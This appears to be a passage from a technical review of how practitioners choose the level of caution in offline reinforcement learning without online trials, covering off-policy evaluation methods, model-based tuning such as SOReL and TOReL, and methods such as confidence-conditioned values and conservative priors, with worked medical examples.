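In supervised learning, practitioners tune a model on examples they kept out of training. A photograph with its correct label can test any model this way, but a medical record contains only the result of the treatment the physician chose, so it directly tests a policy only where the policy picks the same treatment.

Agreement over a whole stay can be very rare. **Importance sampling**, a classic form of off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For a policy that always picks one action in each state, only episodes that match it at every step count. The table assumes the 12,991 sepsis stays of ten steps from Sonabend-W and colleagues' study, with the same chance of agreement at each step:

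| Chance that the physician chose the policy's action | Stays that match at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,530 |
| 80% | 1,395 |
| 60% | 79 |
| 40% | 1 |

The estimate for a policy close to current practice is fairly precise, while the estimate for a bolder one might depend on a single patient's data. Because the boldest policies have the noisiest estimates, picking the policy with the highest estimate tends to favour too little caution. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps, which limits the method to short problems.

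Another option is to test a value function for consistency. The value of an action should equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a condition called the Bellman equation. A practitioner could pick the candidate function with the smallest average squared violation of this condition on held-out records, but this test is biased when outcomes are random.

Suppose that after a treatment, half the patients improve and half deteriorate. All those who improve survive (reward 1), and all those who deteriorate die (reward 0). With no discounting, the correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 after improvement and 0 after deterioration. An incorrect value function gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 for the same three states.

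| Function | Average squared error, first step | Average squared error, second step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Wrong | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The wrong function scores better because its values vary less. The correct function's error at the first step comes entirely from chance in the patients' outcomes. To subtract the effect of chance without further assumptions, the practitioner would need two independent outcomes for the same patient in the same condition, but a log contains only one. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

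### Ranking policies by their estimated values

The simplest method ranks policies by the values each learner estimated during training. This works only if errors in the estimates do not change the ranking. That is doubtful when the policies were trained with different caution coefficients, because the penalty often changes the estimates. CQL, for example, lowers the estimated values of rare actions, so a larger coefficient can reduce a policy's estimated value without making the policy worse.

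Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, use this kind of ranking to choose settings for a policy that decides how long buses wait at stops. They trained the policy on less than half a month of location records from a bus route in Chengdu, China. In a simulator of a 43-stop route, it performed about as well as a finely tuned online learner, and sometimes better.

This case was unusually favourable. The buses in the records never waited deliberately, but random traffic delays had much the same effect, so Shen and colleagues could treat long travel times as waits of different lengths. Their training objective also had no penalty for uncertainty or for leaving the data, so the ranking did not require comparing levels of caution.

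#### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates each policy's value separately after training. It keeps the policy fixed and repeatedly trains a new value function to predict

recorded reward + γ × estimated value of the policy's action in the next state.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) scores a policy by its average estimated value at the start of an episode. FQE doesn't search for the best action at each step, which removes one source of overestimation. But it still has to estimate the values of actions that the dataset may not contain, and errors spread through bootstrapping.

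In 2020, Paine and colleagues used FQE to choose settings for offline learners. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues point out in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that those results included substantial overestimates in several domains. FQE also has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate, which Paine and colleagues had tuned online. A practitioner who cannot run trials has to find another way to tune them. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary work that FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL.

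### Choosing the evaluator

Liu and colleagues address this second tuning problem with a method called LSTD-Tournament. It takes several candidate value functions for the same policy, which might come from FQE with different settings, and selects one using held-out records:

1. For each record, it calculates the candidate's error in the Bellman equation, without squaring it.
2. It multiplies the error by the value that one of the candidates gives to the recorded state and action, and averages the products over all records.
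3. It repeats this with every candidate as the multiplier and keeps the largest average, ignoring its sign.
4. It selects the candidate for which this number is smallest.

The correct function's errors average zero for each state and action, so they still average zero after the multiplication, and the function scores 0 in the example above. The wrong function scores 0.0625 because its errors have opposite signs for patients who improve and patients who deteriorate, and the multipliers keep them from cancelling.

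The method assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that the data covers the policy well enough to tell the candidates apart. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's estimated value then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Halving the error takes four times as many records, compared with 16 times for BVFT, an earlier method. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises the limit on the error by only 27%, assuming a 5% permitted chance of failure and the same coverage.

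The experiments tested LSTD-Tournament on the hopping robot with 15 simulators that differed in gravity and another 15 that differed in the amount of noise. Each dataset had 3,200 steps, and the task was to estimate the values of 15 policies. LSTD-Tournament was reliable across these tests, while other methods sometimes did better but failed badly when the true environment changed. LSTD-Tournament also generally beat more complicated methods that had access to the simulators, which surprised the researchers.

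Choosing was hardest when the candidate settings were moderately different. A wrong choice between nearly identical settings does little harm, and very different ones are easy to tell apart from the data. A practitioner therefore doesn't need to compare many closely spaced settings.

The failures matter more for setting caution. All the methods made larger errors as the candidates differed more from the true environment, and most did worse as the share of data from the policy under evaluation fell. LSTD-Tournament can choose between evaluators, but it can't make up for missing evidence about a less cautious policy.

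### Simulating the candidates in a learned model

A practitioner can also train a model of the environment on the records, run every candidate in it and keep the best. This assumes the model ranks the candidates correctly, but its predictions don't have to be accurate.

The model itself must be chosen carefully. A common test compares the next state in each record with one that the model generates. If candidate models differ only in how much randomness they add, the average squared distance between the two states is the real variance plus the simulated variance. The model with the least randomness therefore always scores best, even if the real environment is very noisy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this rule did poorly when noise was high. A hospital that relied on it might choose a model in which risky treatments look safe.

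Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried this approach at a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. Their model finds the three recorded states most similar to the current one and uses what followed them to generate the next state. It never generates a state the plant has not been in. To allow for uncertainty, they divided the data into five blocks of time and built five models, each leaving out one block. They ranked the candidate settings in every model and judged each setting by its worst rank. A setting that came first in four models and fifth in the other would lose to one that always came second or third.

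The researchers simulated 30,000 steps and compared the results with real sensor readings. The nearest-neighbour models produced realistic membrane pressures, while neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. The nearest-neighbour models also generally ranked the settings correctly.

These results provide little evidence about caution, because the program only predicted sensor readings and did not control the plant. The setting tested was the learning rate, which determines how quickly the program adjusts its predictions. In a control problem, a nearest-neighbour model would have to estimate the effects of actions missing from the records. If the largest recorded dose is 10, the model could predict the same effect for a dose of 20 as for a dose of 10, unless it included a penalty for the distance between them.

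More data did not clearly improve the simulations either. A model with a year of data simulated temperature better than one with a week of data, but it simulated turbidity (how cloudy the water is) worse. Results for pressure were mixed.

### SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues (journal version 2026) developed two methods that do all their tuning offline. SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) learns a policy and predicts its real performance. TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) selects settings for other learners, including their caution coefficients.

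#### From the records to a predicted value

SOReL starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it with the records to get a **posterior** distribution. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical, so SOReL approximates it with an ensemble of neural networks. For the robot tasks, it trains ten networks from different starting points and keeps the eight that best predict held-out records. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.

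SOReL then trains a policy in environments drawn from this ensemble. The policy has a memory, so it can use past observations to adapt to the environment it is in. Training maximises the average return over the ensemble, with no penalty for uncertainty. To predict the policy's real performance, SOReL runs it in many sampled environments and takes the median return. A wide spread of returns indicates that the prediction is unreliable.

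#### The regret signal

The median is useful only if the ensemble represents the real environment well. To check this, Fellows and colleagues introduce the **posterior information loss** (PIL). It measures how much the predicted distributions of next states and rewards differ from the true ones, averaged over the posterior and over the states and actions a policy would encounter. They prove that

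regret ≤ 2R × √(1 − e^(−PIL/(1 − γ))),

where R is the largest possible regret and the PIL is the highest for any policy.

This guarantee is weak because, with γ = 0.99, the limit on regret is below the largest possible regret only when the PIL is below about 0.003. The PIL is more useful for comparing models, because a lower PIL always gives a lower limit.

For models that predict bell curves, the PIL has two parts:

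PIL = squared error of the average prediction + disagreement between the models.

Both parts are measured relative to the predicted randomness of the outcome. If the models agree closely but their average is far from the truth, the ensemble is overconfident. SOReL therefore looks for settings that make the PIL small while keeping the two parts about equal.

The theorem considers every possible policy, but in practice the practitioner calculates the PIL on held-out records from the behaviour policy. A model can predict these records perfectly and still be wrong about a treatment that nobody used. The spread of simulated returns may reveal this error, but only if the models disagree about that treatment.

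Fellows and colleagues also show how the upper limit on regret falls with the number of records N. Under standard statistical assumptions, the PIL in the formula is at most proportional to d/N, where d is the number of parameters in the model. With 1,000 parameters, γ = 0.99 and the unknown constant set to 1, the limit exceeds the largest possible regret until there are about 350,000 records. It is 62% of that maximum at one million records and 20% at ten million. They note that such formulas are of little use for judging a particular dataset because the constants are unknown.

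#### How the tuning works

SOReL divides its settings into three groups and tunes them in two stages:

1. It chooses the settings of the networks and the ensemble by minimising the PIL, while keeping error and disagreement roughly equal.
2. It holds these fixed, trains a policy with each combination of the remaining settings and chooses the one with the highest predicted return.

TOReL uses the same two stages for other learners. If a learner has no model of the environment, TOReL trains one solely to compare settings. The predicted returns only have to rank the settings correctly, so their values can be inaccurate.

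Using a separate evaluator reduces the circularity but does not eliminate it. The evaluator doesn't use the learner's own value estimates, and the practitioner can check its predictions against held-out records. But the learner and the evaluator depend on the same dataset, so they can share its gaps and biases.

#### Results for SOReL

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on two simple control tasks and three simulated robots. They collected their own data so that it would include poor, medium and expert behaviour, then increased the dataset's size step by step.

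SOReL's predictions were more accurate than FQE's in a comparison that used a version of each policy without memory, because FQE cannot handle memory. On the running robot, the average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for FQE, counting only dataset sizes where the PIL showed good calibration. On the hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550. SOReL's errors tended to be underestimates, especially with little data.

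The warnings also worked in these tests. With small datasets for the running robot, the spread of returns was wide and the two parts of the PIL did not match, but more data corrected both problems. For the hopping robot, the two parts matched but the spread stayed wide, so a practitioner would still have had reason to be careful.

SOReL can also improve on the policies that produced the data. On part of the running robot's data, its return was almost 1.5 times that of the best recorded policy.

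Two features of the experiments made prediction easier. Fellows and colleagues programmed the rules for ending an episode into the simulations, so the ensemble did not have to learn when a robot falls. They also state that, without prior knowledge of the environment, the data must include poor and medium behaviour as well as expert behaviour.

#### Results for TOReL

TOReL's tests come closer to the problem of setting caution. Fellows and colleagues used it to tune IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL. IQL's settings include how heavily it weights recorded actions with better estimated results. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, has one imitation penalty for the policy and another for the value estimates. MOPO and MOReL train policies in a learned model. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, while MOReL ends a simulated run with a penalty when its models disagree too much.

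For each learner and dataset, they measured the correlation between predicted and real returns across the different settings:

| Learner | Combinations in the search range | Datasets with a strong, statistically significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 9 | 2 of 8 |
| ReBRAC | 56 | 7 of 8 |
| MOPO | 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MOReL | 24 | 5 of 6 |

The ReBRAC results are the best evidence that a practitioner can choose an imitation penalty offline. The largest penalty for its policy was 2,000 times the smallest, and the correlation was at least 0.78 on seven datasets. A high correlation can come mostly from separating terrible settings from reasonable ones, but avoiding the terrible ones is still valuable.

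TOReL is much less reliable for IQL. It also failed for MOReL on varied data from the walking robot, where the correlation was −0.53, so settings with higher predicted returns actually tended to do worse. On expert data from a robot hand, the correlation for ReBRAC was 0.89 for a pen task but only 0.30 for a hammer task. The researchers did not repeat the runs because the experiments already required about 2,000.

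TOReL had a strong and significant positive correlation on six of ten combinations of learner and dataset. Of the four off-policy evaluation methods it was compared with, FQE had one on four combinations and the others on at most one each. Settings chosen with TOReL did at least as well in the simulator as those chosen with the other methods. FQE had a slightly higher correlation than TOReL on three of the ten combinations, so it remains useful as a second check.

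Finally, Fellows and colleagues compared TOReL with online tuning of ReBRAC. The online method needed the following number of steps in the real environment to match TOReL:

| Task | Online steps needed |
|---|---|
| Running robot | 16,000 |
| Hopping robot | 36,000 |
| Robot hand: pen | 7,700 |
| Robot hand: hammer | 5,000 |
| Walking robot | Did not match TOReL within the budget |

An episode for the running robot has 1,000 steps, so TOReL saved about 16 episodes on that task. That saving is trivial in a simulator but could be large if every episode involved a patient or an expensive machine.

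### What hidden trials do to published comparisons

Many papers on offline learning report the score of the best setting found by extensive tuning in the test environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that such scores are often not comparable, because they depend on the amount of tuning as well as the quality of the method.

For example, suppose method X scores 70 at every setting. Method Y's scores vary between settings in a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If each trial reveals a setting's true average, the expected score of the best setting is:

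| Settings tried | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 |
| 10 | 70 | 81 |
| 20 | 70 | 87 |

A paper that reports the best of 20 settings would rank Y well above X, but a practitioner who can try only one setting should use X. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov made a similar point in 2021 by showing how the scores of different methods change with the number of online evaluations. Jackson and colleagues cite the 2021 finding that behaviour cloning, which has no caution coefficient to tune, is effective when few evaluations are possible.

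Jackson and colleagues propose a test that counts every trial. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, which must be the same for all datasets. Chen and colleagues chose separate values for different types of data, so by this definition they used several methods. For each algorithm and dataset, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings. They then simulated tuning 500 times, each time with eight of the 20 policies and one episode per trial.

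None of the ten algorithms was best on all nine datasets. ReBRAC scored highest on five datasets for at least one number of trials, and IQL did so on four. On tasks other than walking, hopping and running, MOPO, MOReL and a related method, COMBO, never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning, regardless of the number of trials. All three were originally tested only on simulated movement tasks.

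Published coefficients are the settings that worked best after many trials in one environment. Without trials, a practitioner with a different dataset may be unable to find a setting that works as well.

### How to spend a small number of real trials

Some practitioners can run a few trials, for example on a single machine or with close supervision. Jackson and colleagues treat the choice between trained policies as a bandit problem. By default, they use an optimistic rule and next try the policy with the highest upper confidence bound. Optimism makes sense because trials can correct an overestimate. When the trials run out, the practitioner deploys the policy with the highest estimated return.

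More trials do not always lead to a better choice at first. On the hopping robot, Jackson and colleagues found "distractor policies", which have a lower average score than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 90, while five others score 100 in 40% of episodes and 60 in the rest, for an average of 76. After one trial of each policy, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five outscores the steady one, so a practitioner with only six trials would usually choose badly. Repeated trials would correct the mistake.

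Comparing more policies strengthened this effect, so with a small budget it is better to test a few policies several times than many policies once.

The number of trials also limits how small a difference they can detect, so a few trials can rule out a disastrous setting but can't reliably choose between two good ones. For a 95% chance of choosing the better of two policies, a hospital needs about 19 patients per policy if the survival rates are 75% and 50%, but about 430 if they are 75% and 70%.

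Offline evaluation can reduce the number of policies that need trials. For example, TOReL could discard the settings with the lowest predicted returns, leaving a short list for the bandit. But Fellows and colleagues compared offline and online tuning as alternatives, so their results do not show how well the combination works.

A practitioner can also use new data to fine-tune a single policy after deployment, but the best settings for fine-tuning depend on how much the environment has changed. Coblin and colleagues trained a prediction program on six months of data from the water plant and used the next six months to simulate fine-tuning at different learning rates. Low learning rates worked well when deployment began one week after the data ended. As the gap grew to one month and then three, the lowest rates did worse because the program had to adapt more.

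Their simulation did not predict this pattern. The best learning rates in simulation were similar for all three periods, even when they started it from states resembling the period they wanted to predict. Choosing those states required readings from the deployment period, which a practitioner would not have in advance. They suggest starting from the latest readings before deployment, but did not test this.

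### A procedure for practitioners

The steps below combine these methods. There is evidence for several of them separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Start with a clone of the recorded behaviour.** The average recorded return estimates how well the behaviour policy performs, without off-policy evaluation. This step has good support, both from statistics and from the strong results of cloning when trials are scarce.

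2. **Choose a few widely spaced caution coefficients in advance.** Liu and colleagues' results suggest that close candidates add little, and Jackson and colleagues found that long lists make online selection harder. The exact number and spacing are a matter of judgement.

3. **Keep separate records for evaluation.** For medical data, all the records of one patient should stay in the same part. If conditions change over time, the evaluation records should come from the latest period. This is standard statistical practice, but with little data it also leaves less for training.

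4. **Count the records behind each departure from current practice.** Theory and Liu and colleagues' experiments both support checking coverage. There is no tested cutoff for the number of records.

5. **Train an ensemble and check it before simulating the policies.** The prediction error and the disagreement between models should be small and roughly equal. Fellows and colleagues have evidence for this check on simulated robots with varied data. If the check fails, the practitioner should keep the clone or collect better data.

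6. **Rank the coefficients with two different evaluators.** One could be the ensemble and the other FQE, with LSTD-Tournament to choose FQE's settings. Judging each coefficient by its worse rank would guard against a failure of either evaluator. Coblin and colleagues tested a worst-rank rule for learning rates, but not for caution.

7. **If the leading policies are too close to separate, choose the most cautious of them.** Its estimate usually depends on more records, and a mistake is likely to cost less. This follows from the arguments about coverage and has no direct experimental support.

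8. **Use any real trials on two or three policies, including the clone.** Each should get several trials before the practitioner rejects it, unless it proves dangerous. Simulated tuning supports the use of repeated trials, but the best way to combine them with an offline ranking is unknown.

9. **Repeat the tuning when the dataset changes substantially.** Fellows and colleagues recommend this, although they kept most settings fixed as their own datasets grew, to save computing time.

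## Can a learner avoid fixing its caution in advance?

The procedure at the end of the previous section still produces a single coefficient, fixed before the policy is used on patients. Several methods are designed to avoid this. Some set the trade-off from the data or leave it open until deployment. Others replace the coefficient with a quantity that is easier to judge, or loosen the constraint during training. Each still has a setting that affects caution, and researchers mostly chose it by running policies in a simulator.

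### Matching the best trade-off in hindsight

A learner has to decide how thin the coverage of a decision can be before it stops relying on the estimates. Suppose a good policy makes 90% of its decisions where the coverage ratio is 2, 9% where it is 20, and 1% where it is 2,000. If the learner relies only on decisions with a ratio up to some limit C, its estimation error grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of records. It also loses whatever the remaining decisions would have contributed. Leaving out constants, and assuming that every ignored decision is a complete loss, the total in percentage points is:

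| Limit C | 1,000 records | 100,000 records | 100 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 141 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

The best limit rises as the dataset grows, and some algorithms require the practitioner to set it. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that holds for every C at once, although C appears nowhere in their algorithm. The guarantee is therefore as good as the best row for the dataset at hand, much as the lower-confidence-bound rule adapts to C* without knowing it. The algorithm works as follows:

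1. For each policy, it collects all the value functions whose excess error in the Bellman equation is at most ε.
2. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

The excess error is a function's average squared error minus the smallest error that any candidate function achieves on the same targets. Subtracting this minimum removes the effect of chance that misled the consistency test in the previous section. In that example, the correct function has an excess error of 0 and the wrong one about 0.03. The subtraction works only if the candidates include a good prediction for every target, an assumption called completeness.

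The algorithm applies caution once, to the value of the whole policy, instead of subtracting a penalty at every decision. Xie and colleagues show that this can reduce the amount of data needed. If values are weighted sums of 100 features and there are few actions, their guarantee needs about a hundredth as many records as an earlier guarantee with step-by-step penalties, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that the chosen policy is never much worse than the behaviour policy, which always has a coverage ratio of 1.

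The remaining choice is ε, and a larger ε means more caution. The theorem sets it to

139 × V² × ln(F × P / δ) / n + 39 × misfit,

where V is the largest possible total reward, F and P are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With survival as the reward, a million functions, a million policies and δ = 5%, the first part rules out nothing until there are about 4,300 records. The misfit measures how badly the best candidate function fits, which a practitioner does not know and more data does not reduce. If ε is too small, the algorithm may discard the correct function and lose the guarantee.

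#### The cost of computing it

Nobody can run this algorithm on a large problem, because it has to score every policy separately. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a practical version called PSPI. In each round, it finds the value function that minimises

value of the starting state + λ × excess error,

and then shifts the policy toward the actions that this function rates highly. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. A larger λ gives more weight to the data and less to the worst case, so 1/λ is the caution coefficient.

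The practical version has a weaker guarantee. Halving the proven limit on the ideal algorithm's error takes four times as many records. For the practical version, it takes eight times as many when values are weighted sums of features, and 32 times as many in general.

Here the theory does require the coefficient to fall with more data. If the candidate functions fit perfectly and the dataset grows 1,000-fold, the theorem's value of 1/λ falls about 16-fold in general and 100-fold for weighted sums. The excess error is an average over records, so it does not grow as evidence accumulates, and λ has to grow instead. The paper contains no experiments, and when Li, Misra and colleagues later tested PSPI, they studied wrong rewards, not the choice of λ.

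### Learning every level of caution at once

A learner can also postpone the choice. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that takes δ as an input, along with the state and action. Its output Q(s, a, δ) should be the highest number that the action's true value reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ is more cautious. Training moves each output toward

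max over δ₁, δ₂ ≤ δ of {r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, δ₂) − α√(ln(1/δ₁)/n)},

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and n is the number of records for the state-action pair, counted as at least one.

The penalty is smallest when δ₁ equals δ. Hong and colleagues prove that values rise with δ, so the other part is largest when δ₂ equals δ. If the values are exact, the search over δ₁ and δ₂ changes nothing, so the method learns ordinary lower-confidence-bound scores for every coefficient c = α√ln(1/δ) at once. At α = 1, c is 0.10 for δ = 0.99, 0.83 for δ = 0.5 and 2.63 for δ = 0.001. In the earlier example, where treatment A has 400 records and treatment B has four, the network would score B higher if δ is above about 0.895 and A higher if it is below.

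The practitioner still has to set α, and the theorem only guarantees that some sufficiently large value works. But a poor choice of α matters less than usual, because a different δ can partly compensate for it.

With neural networks, the researchers could not estimate action frequencies accurately enough to separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones. They could estimate how often each state occurs, so they used CQL's penalty with a weight proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the state. Unlike CQL's usual fixed weight, this one shrinks as n grows.

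#### Choosing the level during deployment

While the policy is in use, the program keeps a probability for each of several values of δ. It updates these probabilities by checking how well the action values for each δ satisfy the Bellman equation on the steps observed so far. It then draws a δ and takes the action with the highest value for that δ. The published formula makes the probability proportional to the squared error, which would favour the δ that fits worst. The formula is presumably meant to do the reverse, since the text describes consistency as a substitute for likelihood.

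Even with the reverse formula, the check has two weaknesses. Squared errors are biased when outcomes are random, as the previous section explained. The penalty itself violates the Bellman equation, so when the real environment matches the data, the check tends to favour less caution whether or not that is safe.

The first test suited a method that becomes less cautious. An agent had to cross a grid with lava, and its moves went astray 30% of the time in the training data but only 15% in the test. CQL was too cautious once its coefficient reached 0.2, while the new method became less cautious over ten attempts and found the shorter route.

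The second test used 17 Atari games. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a standard online learner scores 100. REM, which averages random combinations of value networks, has no penalty.

| Dataset | REM | CQL | Fixed δ | Adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample of a learner's whole history | 16.5 | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample of the same history | 60.2 | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
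| First 10% of the history | 73.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

Adapting δ made a clear difference only on the early records, where play was poorest. On the other two datasets, the adaptive version's confidence intervals overlap with those of CQL and the fixed version. REM also beat CQL on the early records, so less caution worked better there. But that dataset is also the largest of the three, so the comparison does not separate the effect of quality from that of size.

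These scores include the episodes in which the program was still adapting, so the comparison is fair. But the program adapts using experience from the real environment, so in a hospital it would be adjusting its caution while treating patients.

### How long the policy will be in use

Whether such experimentation is worthwhile depends on how many decisions remain. Suppose treatment A has an average recovery score of 0.70, while treatment B's true average is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.75. For a single patient, A is the better choice because B's expected score is 0.65. But a hospital with more patients could give B to 50 of them, learn its true average and use the better treatment from then on. Compared with giving everyone A, this loses 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points if B is worse and gains 0.05 points per patient, including the first 50, if B is better. The trial therefore raises the expected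 total score if more than 150 patients remain when it begins, even though the dataset is the same however many remain.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to improve. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened since deployment, try some uncertain actions, and correct its mistakes. Strong caution makes this harder, because a policy that almost never takes an action is unlikely to discover that the action is good.

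They consider the objection that offline learning should just provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later methods. They reply that this is reasonable when new experience is plentiful, but that a narrow starting policy can make later exploration slow and inefficient. They accept that moderate caution may still be necessary, and that a policy could adjust how cautious it is during use.

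There is little direct evidence for the proposal so far. Ni, Jain and colleagues note that tests of adaptability have mostly used very simple problems or small changes to existing tasks. They recommend scoring policies over several consecutive episodes, so that the score includes both the losses from early experiments and the later benefit.

### A prior belief in place of a coefficient

A practitioner may find it easier to say how well an untested treatment is likely to work than to choose a penalty weight. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, start from the belief that every action has a low value μ until the data shows otherwise. In the version for neural networks, training minimises

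squared error in the Bellman equation + α × average of (estimated value − μ)².

A larger α or a lower μ means more caution. For a one-step decision with n records averaging x, if the first term is a sum over records and the second applies once to each treatment, the estimate is

(nx + αμ) / (n + α).

The switching margin in the illustration with expert doctors comes from this formula, where μ was the typical alternative and α was the ratio σ²/τ². With μ = 0 and α = 1, treatment A's estimate is 0.698 from 400 records averaging 0.70, and treatment B's is 0.68 from four records averaging 0.85, so the program chooses A. With 25 times as many records of both treatments and the same averages, it chooses B.

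The prior fades in this way only if the first term is a sum of errors over the records. Neural-network training usually averages errors over a batch, so a fixed α has the same relative weight in a small dataset as in a large one. To represent the same prior belief, α would have to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Valdettaro and colleagues prove that with a low enough μ and a weak enough prior, every action whose value can be established from the data scores higher than every action whose value cannot. The theorem covers environments with no randomness and a finite number of states and actions. To choose μ, they suggest either subtracting the lowest recorded reward from all rewards and setting μ to 0, which can be too pessimistic, or setting μ to the value of a harmless default, such as a robot standing still.

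They found no obvious default for α, so they tuned it for each task in the simulator, and sometimes μ as well. The table averages their published scores over the running, hopping and walking robots. SAC is the online algorithm they built their method on, and it has no protection against unsupported actions.

| Type of data | SAC | Cloning | CQL | IQL | Conservative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
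| Random | 13.5 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Medium | 18.6 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Medium-replay | 2.6 | 24.8 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 79.7 |
| Medium-expert | 10.3 | 62.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Expert | 0.2 | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.8 | 105.3 |

The unprotected learner beat CQL and IQL on random data but scored near zero on expert data, so caution was still necessary when the data was good. On expert data, the conservative prior scored only 3 points higher than behavior cloning. The conservative prior also had an advantage of unknown size over the other methods because its settings were tuned, while their scores come from earlier work.

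On medium data from the running robot, reducing caution improved the score up to a point, after which training became unstable. Too much caution lowered the score more gradually. If this pattern is common, a practitioner who cannot test settings should choose one on the cautious side.

### A calibrated error rate

Another approach replaces the coefficient with a permitted rate of false alarms. *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) applies this approach to diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The paper trains one model with two outputs, a "background" output that imitates all the recorded actions and a "good" output that imitates the 20% with the highest estimated advantage.

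At each step, the program compares how likely the partly generated action is under the two outputs and adds up the evidence. It stays near the background output until the evidence for the good output approaches a threshold, then moves toward the good output. To set the threshold, the program generates several thousand actions assuming the background output is correct and picks the level of evidence that only a fraction α of them exceed, so a smaller α means more caution.

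With 5,000 generated actions, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus 1.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for α = 20% but is of little use for α = 0.1%, the smallest value tested. Guaranteeing a rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target would take about 1.8 million generated actions, although the model can generate these without new records.

The error rate is also the chance of moving toward the good output when the background output is correct. This is narrower than a doctor might expect, because it does not cover the chance that the chosen treatment is worse than current practice. The test of Sonabend-W and colleagues comes closer to controlling that chance. If the learner has overrated a treatment that only four patients received, those four records may enter the "good" group, and calibrating α does not correct the mistake.

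In the experiments, the measured false-alarm rate closely followed the target. Lowering α reduced the share of unusual actions, meaning those unlike the actions recorded in similar situations, but also modestly reduced reward. On medium-replay data from the hopping robot, the calibrated method scored 329 with 1.8% unusual actions, while a method that simply followed estimated values scored 363 with 6.3%. Both scores are poor, since an expert policy scores over 3,000 on this task. On medium data from the walking robot, the calibrated method had a lower reward and more unusual actions than the other method.

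Sun and Cheng chose the α they reported by its average reward in the simulator. A user could instead set α in advance as a tolerance for false alarms, but the experiments do not establish which tolerance leads to a good policy.

### Learning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dispute that a learner needs a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models and, like SOReL, trains a policy with a memory to maximise the average reward across the ensemble.

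Two slot machines illustrate the idea. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. A learner with a large enough penalty always plays the first, for an average payout of 0.50. A learner without one tries the second and keeps whichever seems better. If ten of its 100 plays are enough to tell which is better, it averages 0.48 when the second machine pays out 30% of the time and 0.80 when it pays out 80% of the time. This advantage depends on being able to try again, so it would not extend to an irreversible treatment.

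Without a penalty, overestimated values become a serious problem. NEUBAY reduces it by simulating hundreds of steps before relying on an estimated value. With γ = 0.99, an error in that value is discounted to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. Long simulations also accumulate errors, so NEUBAY ends a simulation when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

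Stopping simulations earlier made the learner less cautious, though it looks like the safer choice. The shorter simulations relied more on estimated values, which became far too high. When simulations stopped once disagreement exceeded the level that 90% of the recorded steps stay below, the average score on 12 standard robot datasets fell from 80 to 23.

The results differ by type of dataset:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
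|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The third group includes the nearly expert datasets from one collection. NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, but the leading cautious method had a higher average on each of the four groups of tasks. The difference was small on the 12 standard robot datasets, where NEUBAY averaged 80.1 against 83.6, and large in the mazes, where it averaged 28.8 against 64.9.

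Ni, Derman and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight, which gives more direct evidence about caution than a comparison between methods:

| Penalty weight | 12 standard robot datasets | 9 narrower robot datasets | 3 robot-hand datasets | 4 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
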